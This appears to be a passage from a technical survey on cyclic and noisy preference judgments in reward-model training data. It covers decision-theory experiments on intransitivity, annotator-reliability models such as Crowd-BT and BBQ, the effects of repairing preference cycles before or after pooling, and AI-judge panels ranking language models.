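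If an annotator's answers form a cycle because her ranking changed between them, none of them is wrong. Each reflects the ranking she held at the time, and pooling them unrepaired counts each one once. If her preference is truly cyclic, any repair replaces it with one she doesn't hold. Even without repair, a Bradley-Terry model would treat a three-item cycle as three ties, but a preference model with a cyclic component could learn it.

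### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for individual cycles comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe its design in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each of them judged all ten pairs of five gambles, in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. They judged each pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

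Tversky thought that some people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but go by the chance when the difference is large. If each gamble in a series has a larger prize and a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before, such a person would prefer each gamble to the previous one, yet prefer the first to the last. Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if she chose A more than half the time, and he reported cycles in these preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 with a corrected test and found that only one person's cycle was statistically significant.

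Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the criterion itself. In their example, an academic meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two places to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, and ranking the places by distance from each building gives the same three rankings as Condorcet's three annotators. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, with each place chosen over the next two-thirds of the time, although she follows a consistent ranking every day.

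They proposed a different test. If every answer comes from some ranking, then

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2,

because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences. The academic's total is exactly 2. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has a total of 2.1 and fails, even though her majorities are transitive. With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can explain a person's choice proportions exactly when every set of three passes the test in both directions.

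The proportions for six of Tversky's eight participants failed, but only one failure was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting datasets showed significant violations, both from the same student.

The number of cycles in an annotator's answers is a poor guide to whether her underlying preferences are cyclic. Each dataset contained 200 sets of three answers. The two datasets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cycles, but others that a mixture of rankings could explain contained up to 55.

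### Birnbaum's reply

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak but objected that the new test also relied on choice proportions. He gave an example of two people who each answer the same three questions in 100 rounds.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
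| Rounds with the ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with the opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Chose A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Chose B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Chose C over A | 67% | 66% |

Both people pass the test, although the first is consistent in every round and the second in none. A Bradley-Terry model would give almost the same rewards when fitted to either person's answers, since each response wins between 99 and 101 comparisons in both cases. Repairing each round before pooling would not change the first person's answers. If the repair always reversed the second person's answer about A and C, A would have 132 wins and C 68, and A's reward would be about 0.9 higher than C's.

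Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses repeated questions. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed during one block of questions. On each pair she has some chance e, below one half, of giving the wrong answer. If she judges the pair twice in the block, her answers differ when she errs exactly once, so

P(answers differ) = 2e(1 − e).

For example, if 18% of repeated answers differ, e is 10%. Researchers can then count how many people give each full pattern of answers both times and estimate how many truly hold each ranking or cycle.

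The two models differ on when preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that people draw a new ranking for each answer, so a person's earlier answers shouldn't help predict her later ones. In their data, however, 15 of the 18 students gave answers that agreed more between rounds close together than between rounds far apart. This suggests that preferences drift. If so, a cycle within one sitting is more likely to involve an error than a cycle assembled from answers given on different days.

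Analyses using the true-and-error model found few real cycles among gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reported an estimate of 1% for one set of three gambles in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). He also pointed to one of Regenwetter and colleagues' students, who gave the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Independent draws from rankings would produce that cycle in at most 32% of rounds. But such a result could have appeared in any of the experiment's five sets of four gambles, so Birnbaum left open whether it was real.

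### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for lotteries that would produce more cycles. They gave 100 students 11 sets of three lotteries. The students chose between each pair in a set, ranked all three, did an unrelated task, and then repeated the choices and rankings. The researchers paid them according to one randomly selected answer.

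Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore have cyclic preferences.

Students gave cyclic answers 59% of the time for this set, 26.5% of the time on average across ten sets, and 6% of the time for a control set modelled on earlier experiments. Most cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the likelier-winner rule predicts. For the lotteries above, 101 of the 200 sets of answers formed the cycle Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Independent draws from changing rankings could produce a given cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%.

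Slips don't explain the cycles well either. The 51 students who changed the fewest answers between repetitions averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest. If slips caused most cycles, the more consistent students should have had fewer.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of students held the usual cycle in those sets, and 18% on average across all 11. The 51% estimate is for the lotteries above, where 26 students gave the same cycle both times. The model fitted that set poorly because 33 students gave the cycle only in the first round and 13 only in the second. The ranking task between the rounds may have changed their preferences.

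These answers also show how much a repair could change the rewards in real data. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 400, that each lottery won, and how these totals would change if a repair reversed the same answer in all 101 of the usual cycles.

| Treatment of the 101 cycles | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Wins for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 203 | 214 | 183 |
| "Y over X" reversed | 304 | 113 | 183 |
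| "Z over Y" reversed | 203 | 315 | 82 |
| "X over Z" reversed | 102 | 214 | 284 |

Any of the three lotteries can come first, depending on which answer the repair reverses. Pooling first gives more guidance. In the pooled votes, Y beats X by 143 to 57, Z beats Y by 129 to 71, and X beats Z by 146 to 54. Kemeny's rule reverses the weakest majority, Z over Y, and ranks the lotteries Y, X, Z. The unrepaired win totals give the same order, although a Bradley-Terry fit would predict that 55% of choices between Y and Z favour Y, when only 35.5% did.

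The ranking task is relevant to InstructGPT, which collected rankings instead of separate comparisons. For the lotteries above, students put Y first in 48.5% of their rankings but chose it over Z in only 35.5% of pairwise choices. If both came from the same mixture of rankings, Y couldn't come first more often than it beats Z. Across the ten sets, when students had chosen Z over Y, they kept that order in only 47% of their rankings, whereas repeated pairwise choices agreed 68% of the time. Asking for a ranking can therefore change which of two options people prefer, as well as removing their cycles.

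### Evidence from response times

The true-and-error model depends on its assumptions about noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) develops a method that uses the time people take to choose and needs fewer such assumptions. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. They also make more errors on close choices, so slow answers are more likely to be errors.

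Their method infers that a person prefers A to B if

p(A) F_A(t) ≥ p(B) F_B(t) for every time t,

with a strict inequality at some t. Here p(A) is the share of her answers that favour A, and F_A(t) is the share of those answers that she gives within time t. In other words, whatever deadline one sets, she has chosen A at least as often as B by then. The paper proves that her average strength of preference must then favour A, whatever the shape of the noise, provided that the noise averages zero and that a stronger preference at the moment of choice always gives a faster answer.

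This can rule out a changing ranking as the explanation for a cycle. If every answer comes from one of several sets of scores, the average gap between A and B is the gap between their average scores. As long as the mixture of scores is the same for every pair, average scores can't form a cycle, however often the ranking changes.

The method also allows error rates to differ between pairs, unlike the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used. Suppose someone always ranks A above B above C, but errs 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 25% of the time on A against C. Her total in the earlier inequality is 2.15, so she fails that test despite having a fixed ranking. Her three choices would form a cycle about 23% of the time.

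Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older lottery experiments, one in which 60 people made 960 choices each and one in which 30 people made 200 choices each. The method identified every preference in 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of these were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The most common cycles came from people who repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance for a much larger prize.

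The paper calls this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. It is the strongest evidence here that some cycles are real, but it depends on the assumed link between how quickly people choose and how strong their preference is. Among the cycles in people's majority choices, the method confirmed only 19% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be noise or real.

### One annotator as a small electorate

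The academic who chooses meeting places is like a committee of three voters, one for each teaching day. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majority preferences. So whatever pattern one person's majority choices form, she may have had a consistent ranking each time she answered.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued from experiments and theory that utility theory can't even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations, because it requires transitivity. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, May's participants made each comparison only once. We therefore can't tell from their cycles alone whether they slipped, changed their rankings, or had truly cyclic preferences.

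If an annotator draws on several rankings, choosing one to represent her aggregates them, and the repair method serves as the voting rule. Repairing before pooling therefore aggregates twice, first within each annotator and then across annotators, which can change the winner. Suppose three annotators each compare A with B ten times. Two choose A six times each, and the third always chooses B. Pooling their answers gives B 18 votes to 12. A hard repair, which makes each annotator's answers fit one ranking, gives A 20 votes to 10. It counts the first two annotators' eight votes for B as votes for A, much as a winner-takes-all election gives a whole district to its majority. A soft repair would keep the 18–12 result.

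### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges by several priorities that she may be unable to reconcile. One priority might be to save as many lives as possible, and another to protect her family. Each priority is a consistent ranking of decision rules. A decision rule specifies an output for every possible input, such as a chatbot's response to every prompt.

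To compare two outputs for one input, the person considers how much each priority gains if the rule gives the first output instead of the second. This gain may depend on what the rule does for other inputs, so she summarises it across all possible rules, for example by averaging. She then adds up the weighted evidence for each output separately. If there is little evidence for either, she is indifferent. If there is strong and similar evidence for both, she is in conflict and may answer arbitrarily if forced to choose.

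Flanigan and Si prove that models based on a single score, including Bradley-Terry, are equivalent to a special case of theirs. In that case, a priority's gain from an output never depends on what the rule does for other inputs, a condition they call perfect separability. The thresholds for indifference and conflict are also zero, so the person always leans towards whichever side has more evidence. The weighted priorities then add up to one score for each output, so the person's preferences can't form a cycle. Having several priorities therefore doesn't by itself cause cycles. They can arise if the person chooses whichever output wins on more priorities, as in the voting-style model discussed earlier.

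A second theorem concerns priorities that depend entirely on what happens elsewhere. Suppose a rule gives out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to Ann or Bob, and a person wants them to have one each. Giving Ann the first good is right if Bob gets the second and wrong if Ann gets both. When the person considers the first good alone, these possibilities cancel out. The theorem shows that the person's answers would be the same without this priority, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it.

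A repair can't recover a priority that the answers don't reflect. Flanigan and Si also suggest that less extreme priorities of this kind may explain some apparent inconsistency in comparison data, since people have to compress a view about the whole rule into an answer about one case. In their simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. It would also avoid forcing people to give arbitrary answers that a repair might later reverse. Flanigan and Si don't measure how often annotators have such priorities.

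### What repeated comparisons can tell apart

Asking an annotator about the same pair twice measures how often her answers change, but not why. If she has a fixed preference for A and slips 20% of the time, her two answers will differ 32% of the time. They will also differ 32% of the time if she never slips but draws a new ranking for each answer, and 80% of her rankings put A above B. Repairing her answers could be justified in the first case but would discard real preferences in the second.

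Repeating all three comparisons in a cycle is more informative. Suppose an annotator slips 10% of the time on every pair. If her true ranking is A, B, C, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in both rounds less than 1% of the time. If her true preferences form that cycle, she will give those answers in both rounds 53% of the time. An annotator who draws on the academic's three rankings independently for each answer will do so about 9% of the time. These cases are much harder to separate when slip rates are higher or there are only a few annotators.

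An annotator can also repeat a mistake, either because she misunderstands the instructions or because she remembers her first answer and copies it. Researchers put other questions between repetitions of a question to reduce the effect of memory, but Birnbaum warned that no particular number of them guarantees independent answers.

Judging text differs from choosing between gambles in ways that affect all three explanations. People could see a gamble's prizes and probabilities at a glance, while responses can differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, which leaves more room for slips and competing criteria. Participants in the lottery experiments also chose for themselves, so a preference for the riskier gamble wasn't wrong, but an annotator who prefers a response because she missed a factual error has made a mistake, even if she would make it again. Response times would also be harder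 to interpret, since she may skim a text she has already read.

The rates of cycles in these experiments can't be used to estimate how often annotators contradict themselves about text either. Butler and Pogrebna's students gave cyclic answers 6% of the time for one set of lotteries and 59% for another, and the researchers had chosen most of the sets to provoke cycles.

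## Statistical models of annotator noise

If an annotator's cycle comes from a mistake, repairing it could remove the mistake or add another. Models of annotator noise quantify how the likelihood of each depends on her error rate and the number of comparisons she makes. With these models, one can also leave the cycles in place and estimate how far to trust each annotator, instead of repairing cycles before or after pooling.

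### The average effect of repairing one cycle

Suppose an annotator's true ranking is A, B, C, and each of her three answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Her answers can form a cycle in two ways.

| Her answers | Probability | At e = 0.2 | Wrong answers | Average after reversing one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | e(1 − e)² | 12.8% | 1 | 4/3 |
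| B over A, C over B, A over C | e²(1 − e) | 3.2% | 2 | 5/3 |

The two probabilities add up to e(1 − e), or 16% at e = 0.2. A random reversal raises the average by 1/3 when one answer is wrong, as in the previous section, and lowers it by 1/3 when two are wrong. The expected change in the number of wrong answers is therefore

[e(1 − e)² − e²(1 − e)] / 3 = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) / 3.

Reversing a randomly chosen answer in each cycle increases the expected number of wrong answers whenever the error rate e is between 0 and one half. At e = 0.2, the expected number rises by 0.032, from 0.600 to 0.632, and the share of correct answers falls from 0.800 to about 0.789. Reversing an answer helps only if it is more likely wrong than right, and at this error rate a randomly chosen answer from one of these cycles is wrong only 40% of the time.

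Random reversals harm a Bradley-Terry reward less than the fall in accuracy suggests. They leave the average win totals unchanged, as shown earlier, so they add noise to the reward without biasing it.

More comparisons by the same annotator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose she judges all six pairs of four responses, again with e = 0.2, and the developer replaces her answers with the nearest ranking. In 21% of cases, her answers contain two cycles that share exactly one comparison, and reversing that comparison is the only one-step repair. The shared comparison is wrong 65% of the time, so reversing it usually corrects an error. In another 22% of cases, her answers contain a single cycle, and the developer still has to guess which of its three comparisons to reverse. Together, these repairs raise the share of correct answers from 0.800 to about 0.804.

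Asking the same question several times also helps. Suppose the annotator answers each pair three times and chooses A over B three times, B over C three times, and C over A twice. The ranking A, B, C implies two wrong answers, while B, C, A and C, A, B each imply four. At e = 0.2, each extra wrong answer makes her answers a quarter as likely, so they are 16 times as likely under A, B, C as under either alternative.

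### Modelling how annotators go wrong

In Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, η_s is the chance that annotator s answers from the shared scores and not from the reversed ones:

P(A beats B) = η_s σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_s) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

An annotator with η_s = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η_s = 1/2 answers at random, and one with η_s = 0 reverses every preference.

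Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replaced reversal with guessing. In their model, called BBQ, an annotator follows Bradley-Terry with probability q_s and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

P(A beats B) = q_s σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_s)/2.

BBQ gives the same probabilities as Crowd-BT with η_s = (1 + q_s)/2, so it can model annotators ranging from random guessers to perfect Bradley-Terry annotators, but not annotators who are systematically wrong.

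The other main approach multiplies the score gap by a reliability, as in the formula with β_s given earlier. Shejole and colleagues trace this heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model to work by Jin and colleagues in 2020, who also proposed a heterogeneous Thurstone model with a normal curve:

P(A beats B) = Φ(β_s (r(A) − r(B)) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β_s can again be negative.

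The two approaches make different predictions about easy comparisons. When the score gap is 1, Crowd-BT with η_s = 0.8 and a reliability multiplier of β_s = 0.57 both predict that an annotator chooses the better response about 64% of the time. When the gap is 4, Crowd-BT predicts 79% and the multiplier predicts 91%. Crowd-BT therefore suits someone who sometimes clicks without reading, while the multiplier suits someone who reads carefully but struggles with fine distinctions. Neither describes an annotator who tends to pick the response on the left. Factor-BT (2019) does, by giving each annotator a probability of answering from such habits instead of from the scores.

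### Estimating scores and reliabilities together

The developer knows neither the scores nor the annotators' reliabilities, but an estimate of either helps to estimate the other. The usual procedure first fits the scores by assuming that all annotators are equally reliable. It then raises the estimated reliability of annotators whose answers fit those scores, lowers it for the rest, and refits the scores, repeating these steps until the estimates converge.

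In the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, the best scores for given reliabilities satisfy

Σ β_s W_is = Σ β_s n_ijs σ(β_s (r_i − r_j))

for every response i, where W_is is the number of wins that annotator s gave it and n_ijs is the number of times she compared it with j. The left side adds over annotators, and the right side over annotators and the other responses. These are the earlier equations for win totals, with each annotator's wins weighted by her reliability.

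The weights can change which response ranks first. Suppose one annotator with a reliability of 1 prefers A to B, and two others, each with a reliability of 0.3, prefer B to A. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts B 0.69 above A, while the weighted fit puts A about 0.70 above B.

For given scores, Shejole and colleagues update each reliability with the formula

β_s = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²),

where d_i is the winner's score minus the loser's in the annotator's i-th comparison and κ_i is a positive weight that the algorithm recalculates each round. Every round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. The final answer may still not be the best one overall, because the joint problem, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, can have several local optima.

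### What a cycle does to an annotator's weight

For an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the sum of the d_i is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

If these are her only answers, her estimated reliability is exactly zero unless all three scores are equal. Joint estimation then gives her cycle no weight, which amounts to deleting it, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats it as three ties. In the earlier example with five annotators, joint estimation would ignore the two cyclic ones. C would then have no wins, and its score would fall without limit unless a penalty stopped it.

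Most annotators also answer other questions, and cycles in those answers are evidence of carelessness. If neighbouring scores differ by 1, an annotator with β_s = 3 gives a cycle in 0.4% of sets of three, one with β_s = 1 in 13%, and one who answers at random in 25%. A single cycle is weak evidence for telling the last two annotators apart, but a high rate of cycles over many prompts distinguishes them.

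A hard repair before the fit can destroy this evidence. Suppose the group's scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, and the annotator above has given only the three answers in her cycle. Reversing "C over A" makes all her answers agree with the group, so her estimated reliability rises from 0 to the maximum of 1. Reversing either of the other two lowers it to about −0.76, and the model then counts her remaining preferences backwards. These errors average out over many cycles if the reversals are random, but not if the repair breaks ties in the group's favour. Someone who answers at random would then get a reliability of about 0.25 instead of 0, because the repair has changed some of her answers to match the group's.

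Soft repair without a penalty does not change the scores or reliabilities fitted by the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model. The likelihood depends on each annotator's answers only through her win totals and pair counts, and the repair preserves both. This extends the earlier result about soft repair to annotators with unequal weights. The conclusion follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tested it.

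The result doesn't carry over to Crowd-BT or BBQ, because their log-odds are not simple differences between scores. BBQ weights each answer by the probability that the annotator was following the scores when she gave it:

γ = q_s y / (q_s y + (1 − q_s)/2),

where y is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer she gave. With q_s = 0.5 and neighbouring scores 1 apart, "A over B" and "B over C" each get a weight of 0.59, while "C over A" gets 0.19. The model thus discounts the answer in the cycle that conflicts most with the group's scores. Unlike a hard repair, it doesn't have to decide which answer was the mistake, and it can revise the weights as the scores change.

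Joint estimation requires the dataset to record who gave each answer, so a developer who has pooled the votes into anonymous counts can no longer use this method.

### The reversed solution

Multiplying every score and every reliability by −1 leaves each product β_s(r(A) − r(B)) unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well with the ranking reversed and the reliable annotators labeled as adversaries. In Crowd-BT, negating the scores and replacing every η_s with 1 − η_s has the same effect. Models that allow only positive reliabilities avoid this problem, as does BBQ with its q_s, but they can't use the answers of someone who has misread the instructions and always picks the worse response.

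In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied this ambiguity for reward models trained on comparisons of simulated robots' behaviour. They found that the starting point determines which solution training reaches. If all scores start at zero and all annotators start with equal trust, the first step is close to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the majority sets the direction. If the scores start at large random values, the first step instead favours whichever annotators happen to agree with those scores.

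They tested both starting points, zero and large random scores, 200 times on artificial preferences from four annotators. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, training reached the correct direction every time from zero, but only 36% of the time from large random scores. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, starting from zero always gave the reversed solution. A larger test covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero worked about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Joint estimation therefore still depends on reliable annotators outnumbering adversaries, but across the whole dataset rather than on each pair.

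The annotators' trust values were also sensible. An annotator who always reversed her preferences got a negative value, so her answers still contributed information. One who reversed them only sometimes got a value near or slightly above zero.

### Tests on real comparisons

Shejole and colleagues compared their method, BoRaEM, with seven others on two datasets with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces looked older. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bradley-Terry model that weights all annotators equally. They repeatedly drew random samples of annotators and checked how often each method picked the top item in a reference ranking. The table gives the share of correctly ordered pairs for faces and passages and, for the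 other datasets, the share of samples in which the method picked that top item.

| Data | Equal weights | Crowd-BT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ages | 79.01% | 79.17% | 79.21% (BoRaEM) |
| Reading passages | 68.04% | 70.02% | 69.59% (BoRaEM) |
| Chatbots (HUMAINE) | 97.40% | 82.70% | 98.50% (BBQ) |
| Compressed images, screened annotators | 98.89% | 97.24% | 99.86% (BBQ) |
| Compressed images, unscreened annotators | 23.59% | 32.44% | 61.42% (BBQ) |

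Weighting annotators helped most where nobody had removed the careless ones. The face dataset's creators had already excluded people who failed test questions with large age gaps, which may explain why weighting gained only 0.2 percentage points there. When Shejole and colleagues added enough artificial spammers to make up 44% of all annotators, the equal-weight model became much worse, while BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models of 2020 held up best.

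The results for BBQ call for some caution. Its advantage was large for picking the best item but tiny for the whole ranking. On the unscreened images, Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for equal weights. For several of the other datasets, the reference ranking was the one the methods produced from the full data, so the test measured stability more than correctness. Two of the three authors worked for a company that sells such ratings and paid for the image study, as the paper discloses.

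Reliability is also hard to estimate from a few answers. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the developer could check ten of her answers against the truth, her measured accuracy could easily be from 55% to 100%. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ did no better than equal weights when there were few annotators or few comparisons from each, and that Crowd-BT could do worse. They suggest Crowd-BT did poorly on the image data because most annotators in that dataset made fewer than 40 comparisons. The contractors behind InstructGPT judged roughly 800 prompts each, a far better basis for estimating reliability, but many crowdsourced datasets have thousands of annotators who each contribute only a few answers.

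Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that modelling annotators' unequal reliability gives more precise scores than ignoring it, if the noise model is correct and the dataset is large. On a slightly larger version of the reading data, their three versions of the model reached a Kendall's tau of 0.368 to 0.375 with the true reading levels, compared with 0.354 for Crowd-BT and 0.340 for plain Bradley-Terry. But plain Bradley-Terry had the lowest squared error in the scores, at 7.8 against 8.7 to 9.0. A better ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward, because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores.

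None of these tests included a method that repairs cycles, so they show that weighting annotators can beat treating them equally, but not that it beats repair.

### Majority votes or every label

Some developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, as described earlier. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out what is lost by doing this when m people label each item. The paper studies classification, but a comparison is also a choice between two labels, and the paper's logistic model has the same form as Bradley-Terry with a linear reward.

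If the model of the annotators is correct and m of them label each item, the variance in the estimated direction of the reward falls in proportion to 1/m when training uses every label, but only in proportion to 1/√m when it uses majority votes. When m is large, the majority's choice on most items is nearly certain in advance, so it carries little information. Only items on which annotators are almost evenly split still provide much information about the weights, and these make up roughly 1/√m of all items.

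Majority votes also exaggerate the size of the reward, by a factor that grows like √m for m annotators. Suppose many pairs have a true reward gap of 1, so that each annotator prefers the better response 73% of the time. A majority of nine annotators prefers it 93% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit to those majorities gives a gap of about 2.7. At a strength setting of 1, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the better response by 14, whereas the true gap would multiply them by 2.7. Nobody can correct this from the majority labels alone, because different combinations of reward size, noise and number of annotators produce the same labels.

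If the noise model is wrong, majority votes work better than the full set of labels. Adding annotators then stops improving the fit to all the labels, because the model's error doesn't average out across people, while majority votes keep improving at their slower rate. This favors pooling and simplifying when a developer has no good model of her annotators. Cheng and colleagues also show that accurately estimating each annotator's reliability and then using every label restores the faster rate.

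Their experiments used images. On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 labels each, training on every label gave lower error and better-calibrated probabilities than training on the majority label. On CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small pictures, the two methods barely differed until the researchers restricted the test to the 441 pictures on which at most 90% of people agreed. The theory also assumes that people share the same underlying scores and differ only in noise, which is more plausible for bird species than for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

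### What comparisons can't identify

A noise model has to assume a cause for disagreement, and the data may not identify that cause. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split on each pair, such as 70% of answers favoring A over B.

| Explanation | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with herself when asked twice |
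|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

A developer might want to average out the disagreement in the first row, train separate models for the two camps in the second, and ask a better question in the third. She can't tell which row describes her data unless she knows who gave which answer, no matter how many answers she collects.

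Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement from the other two explanations. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance across annotators in how strongly each leans towards A, where each lean is scored from −1 to 1. They prove that the gap between the two rates of disagreement in the table is τ/2. Offering a "no preference" option shows how many people are guessing. By using both methods, the developer can tell all three explanations apart. Even then, repeated answers don't show whether a person who changes her answer made a mistake or holds several rankings (see the previous section).

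The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. Their bound requires about 15,000 repeated answers, and four times as many ordinary ones, to guarantee 95% confidence for a single pair whose values lie at least 0.1 from the developer's cut-offs. In simulations, 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each special kind were enough, which is still far more than anyone collects for one pair of responses.

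*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that two answers from each person, even about different prompts, are enough to consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. It also proves that no method can do this by minimising an average loss over anonymous comparisons.

Knowing how much annotators vary doesn't reveal what groups they form. Raheja and Pochhi report a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise preferences aren't enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for asking people about three responses at a time or otherwise enriching the feedback. For example, if half of all annotators rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six rankings are equally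 common. One comparison per person can't distinguish these two populations, but complete rankings can, as can each person's answers on all three pairs.

### Careless annotators and minority tastes

All the reliability models above assume that annotators share one set of scores. If 70% of them consistently rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts neighbouring responses about 0.58 apart, which reflects the split. A model with signed reliabilities gives the minority negative values, so their votes for C count as votes for A. BBQ gives them a reliability near zero, so their votes have almost no effect. In both models, the scores are then fitted as if everyone agreed, and the gaps grow until a penalty stops them. This is appropriate if the minority misunderstood the task, but not if they want something different.

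A minority can lose its influence without holding the opposite view. If length is unrelated to the group's scores, an annotator who always prefers the shorter response will get a reliability near zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. Inconsistency can also be biased in one direction, as in the harm ratings discussed in the section on human preference datasets, and a single reliability can't describe that either.

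An annotator's own cycles can help separate these cases. Over 20 sets of three responses, someone who answers at random gives five cycles on average and has only a 0.3% chance of giving none, whereas the annotator who prefers shorter responses gives none. After a hard repair, both annotators' answers are consistent, so a developer who kept only the repaired data could no longer tell them apart.

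## Experiments with panels of AI judges

Human annotators rarely compare every pair of responses to a prompt, but AI judges can do so cheaply. Researchers can therefore look for cycles in each judge's comparisons and remove them before or after pooling. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, tests the order most directly. It is the 2026 version of the paper behind the pool-first method described earlier, which is called PGED (GED in older versions).

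### The two procedures

Pool first works in four steps for each question:

1. Each judge compares every pair of responses. A preference for A over B adds an arrow from A to B with a weight of 1, and a tie adds nothing.
2. The program adds up the judges' arrows. If two of three judges prefer A to B, the arrow from A to B weighs 2 and the arrow from B to A weighs 1.
3. The program puts the responses in order. It moves any response with no remaining wins to the back and any with no remaining losses to the front. If there are none of either, it takes the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses and places it next from the front. It then deletes every arrow that points backwards in this order.
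4. The program ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and breaks ties alphabetically.

The repair-first procedure applies steps 3 and 4 to each judge's own arrows, which gives one ranking per judge, and then combines the rankings. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of combining them: points for each position (a form of Borda count), Kemeny's rule, pairwise majority, and versions of the last two that give some rankings more weight. A third procedure pools the arrows without repair.

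### Ranking 30 models

In the first experiment, four judges (Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-72B and Mixtral-8x7B) compared the answers of 30 language models to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Hu and colleagues combined the results across instructions into one ranking of the models and measured its rank correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking, where 100 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows results for three of the five ways of combining rankings, and the average over all five.

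| Procedure | Points for position | Kemeny | Pairwise majority | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool first | 66.59 | 71.14 | 77.17 | 72.50 |
| Pool without repair | 64.84 | 69.23 | 75.35 | 70.72 |
| Best single judge, repaired | 65.47 | 70.06 | 73.39 | 70.41 |
| Repair first | 62.82 | 68.44 | 69.34 | 67.27 |

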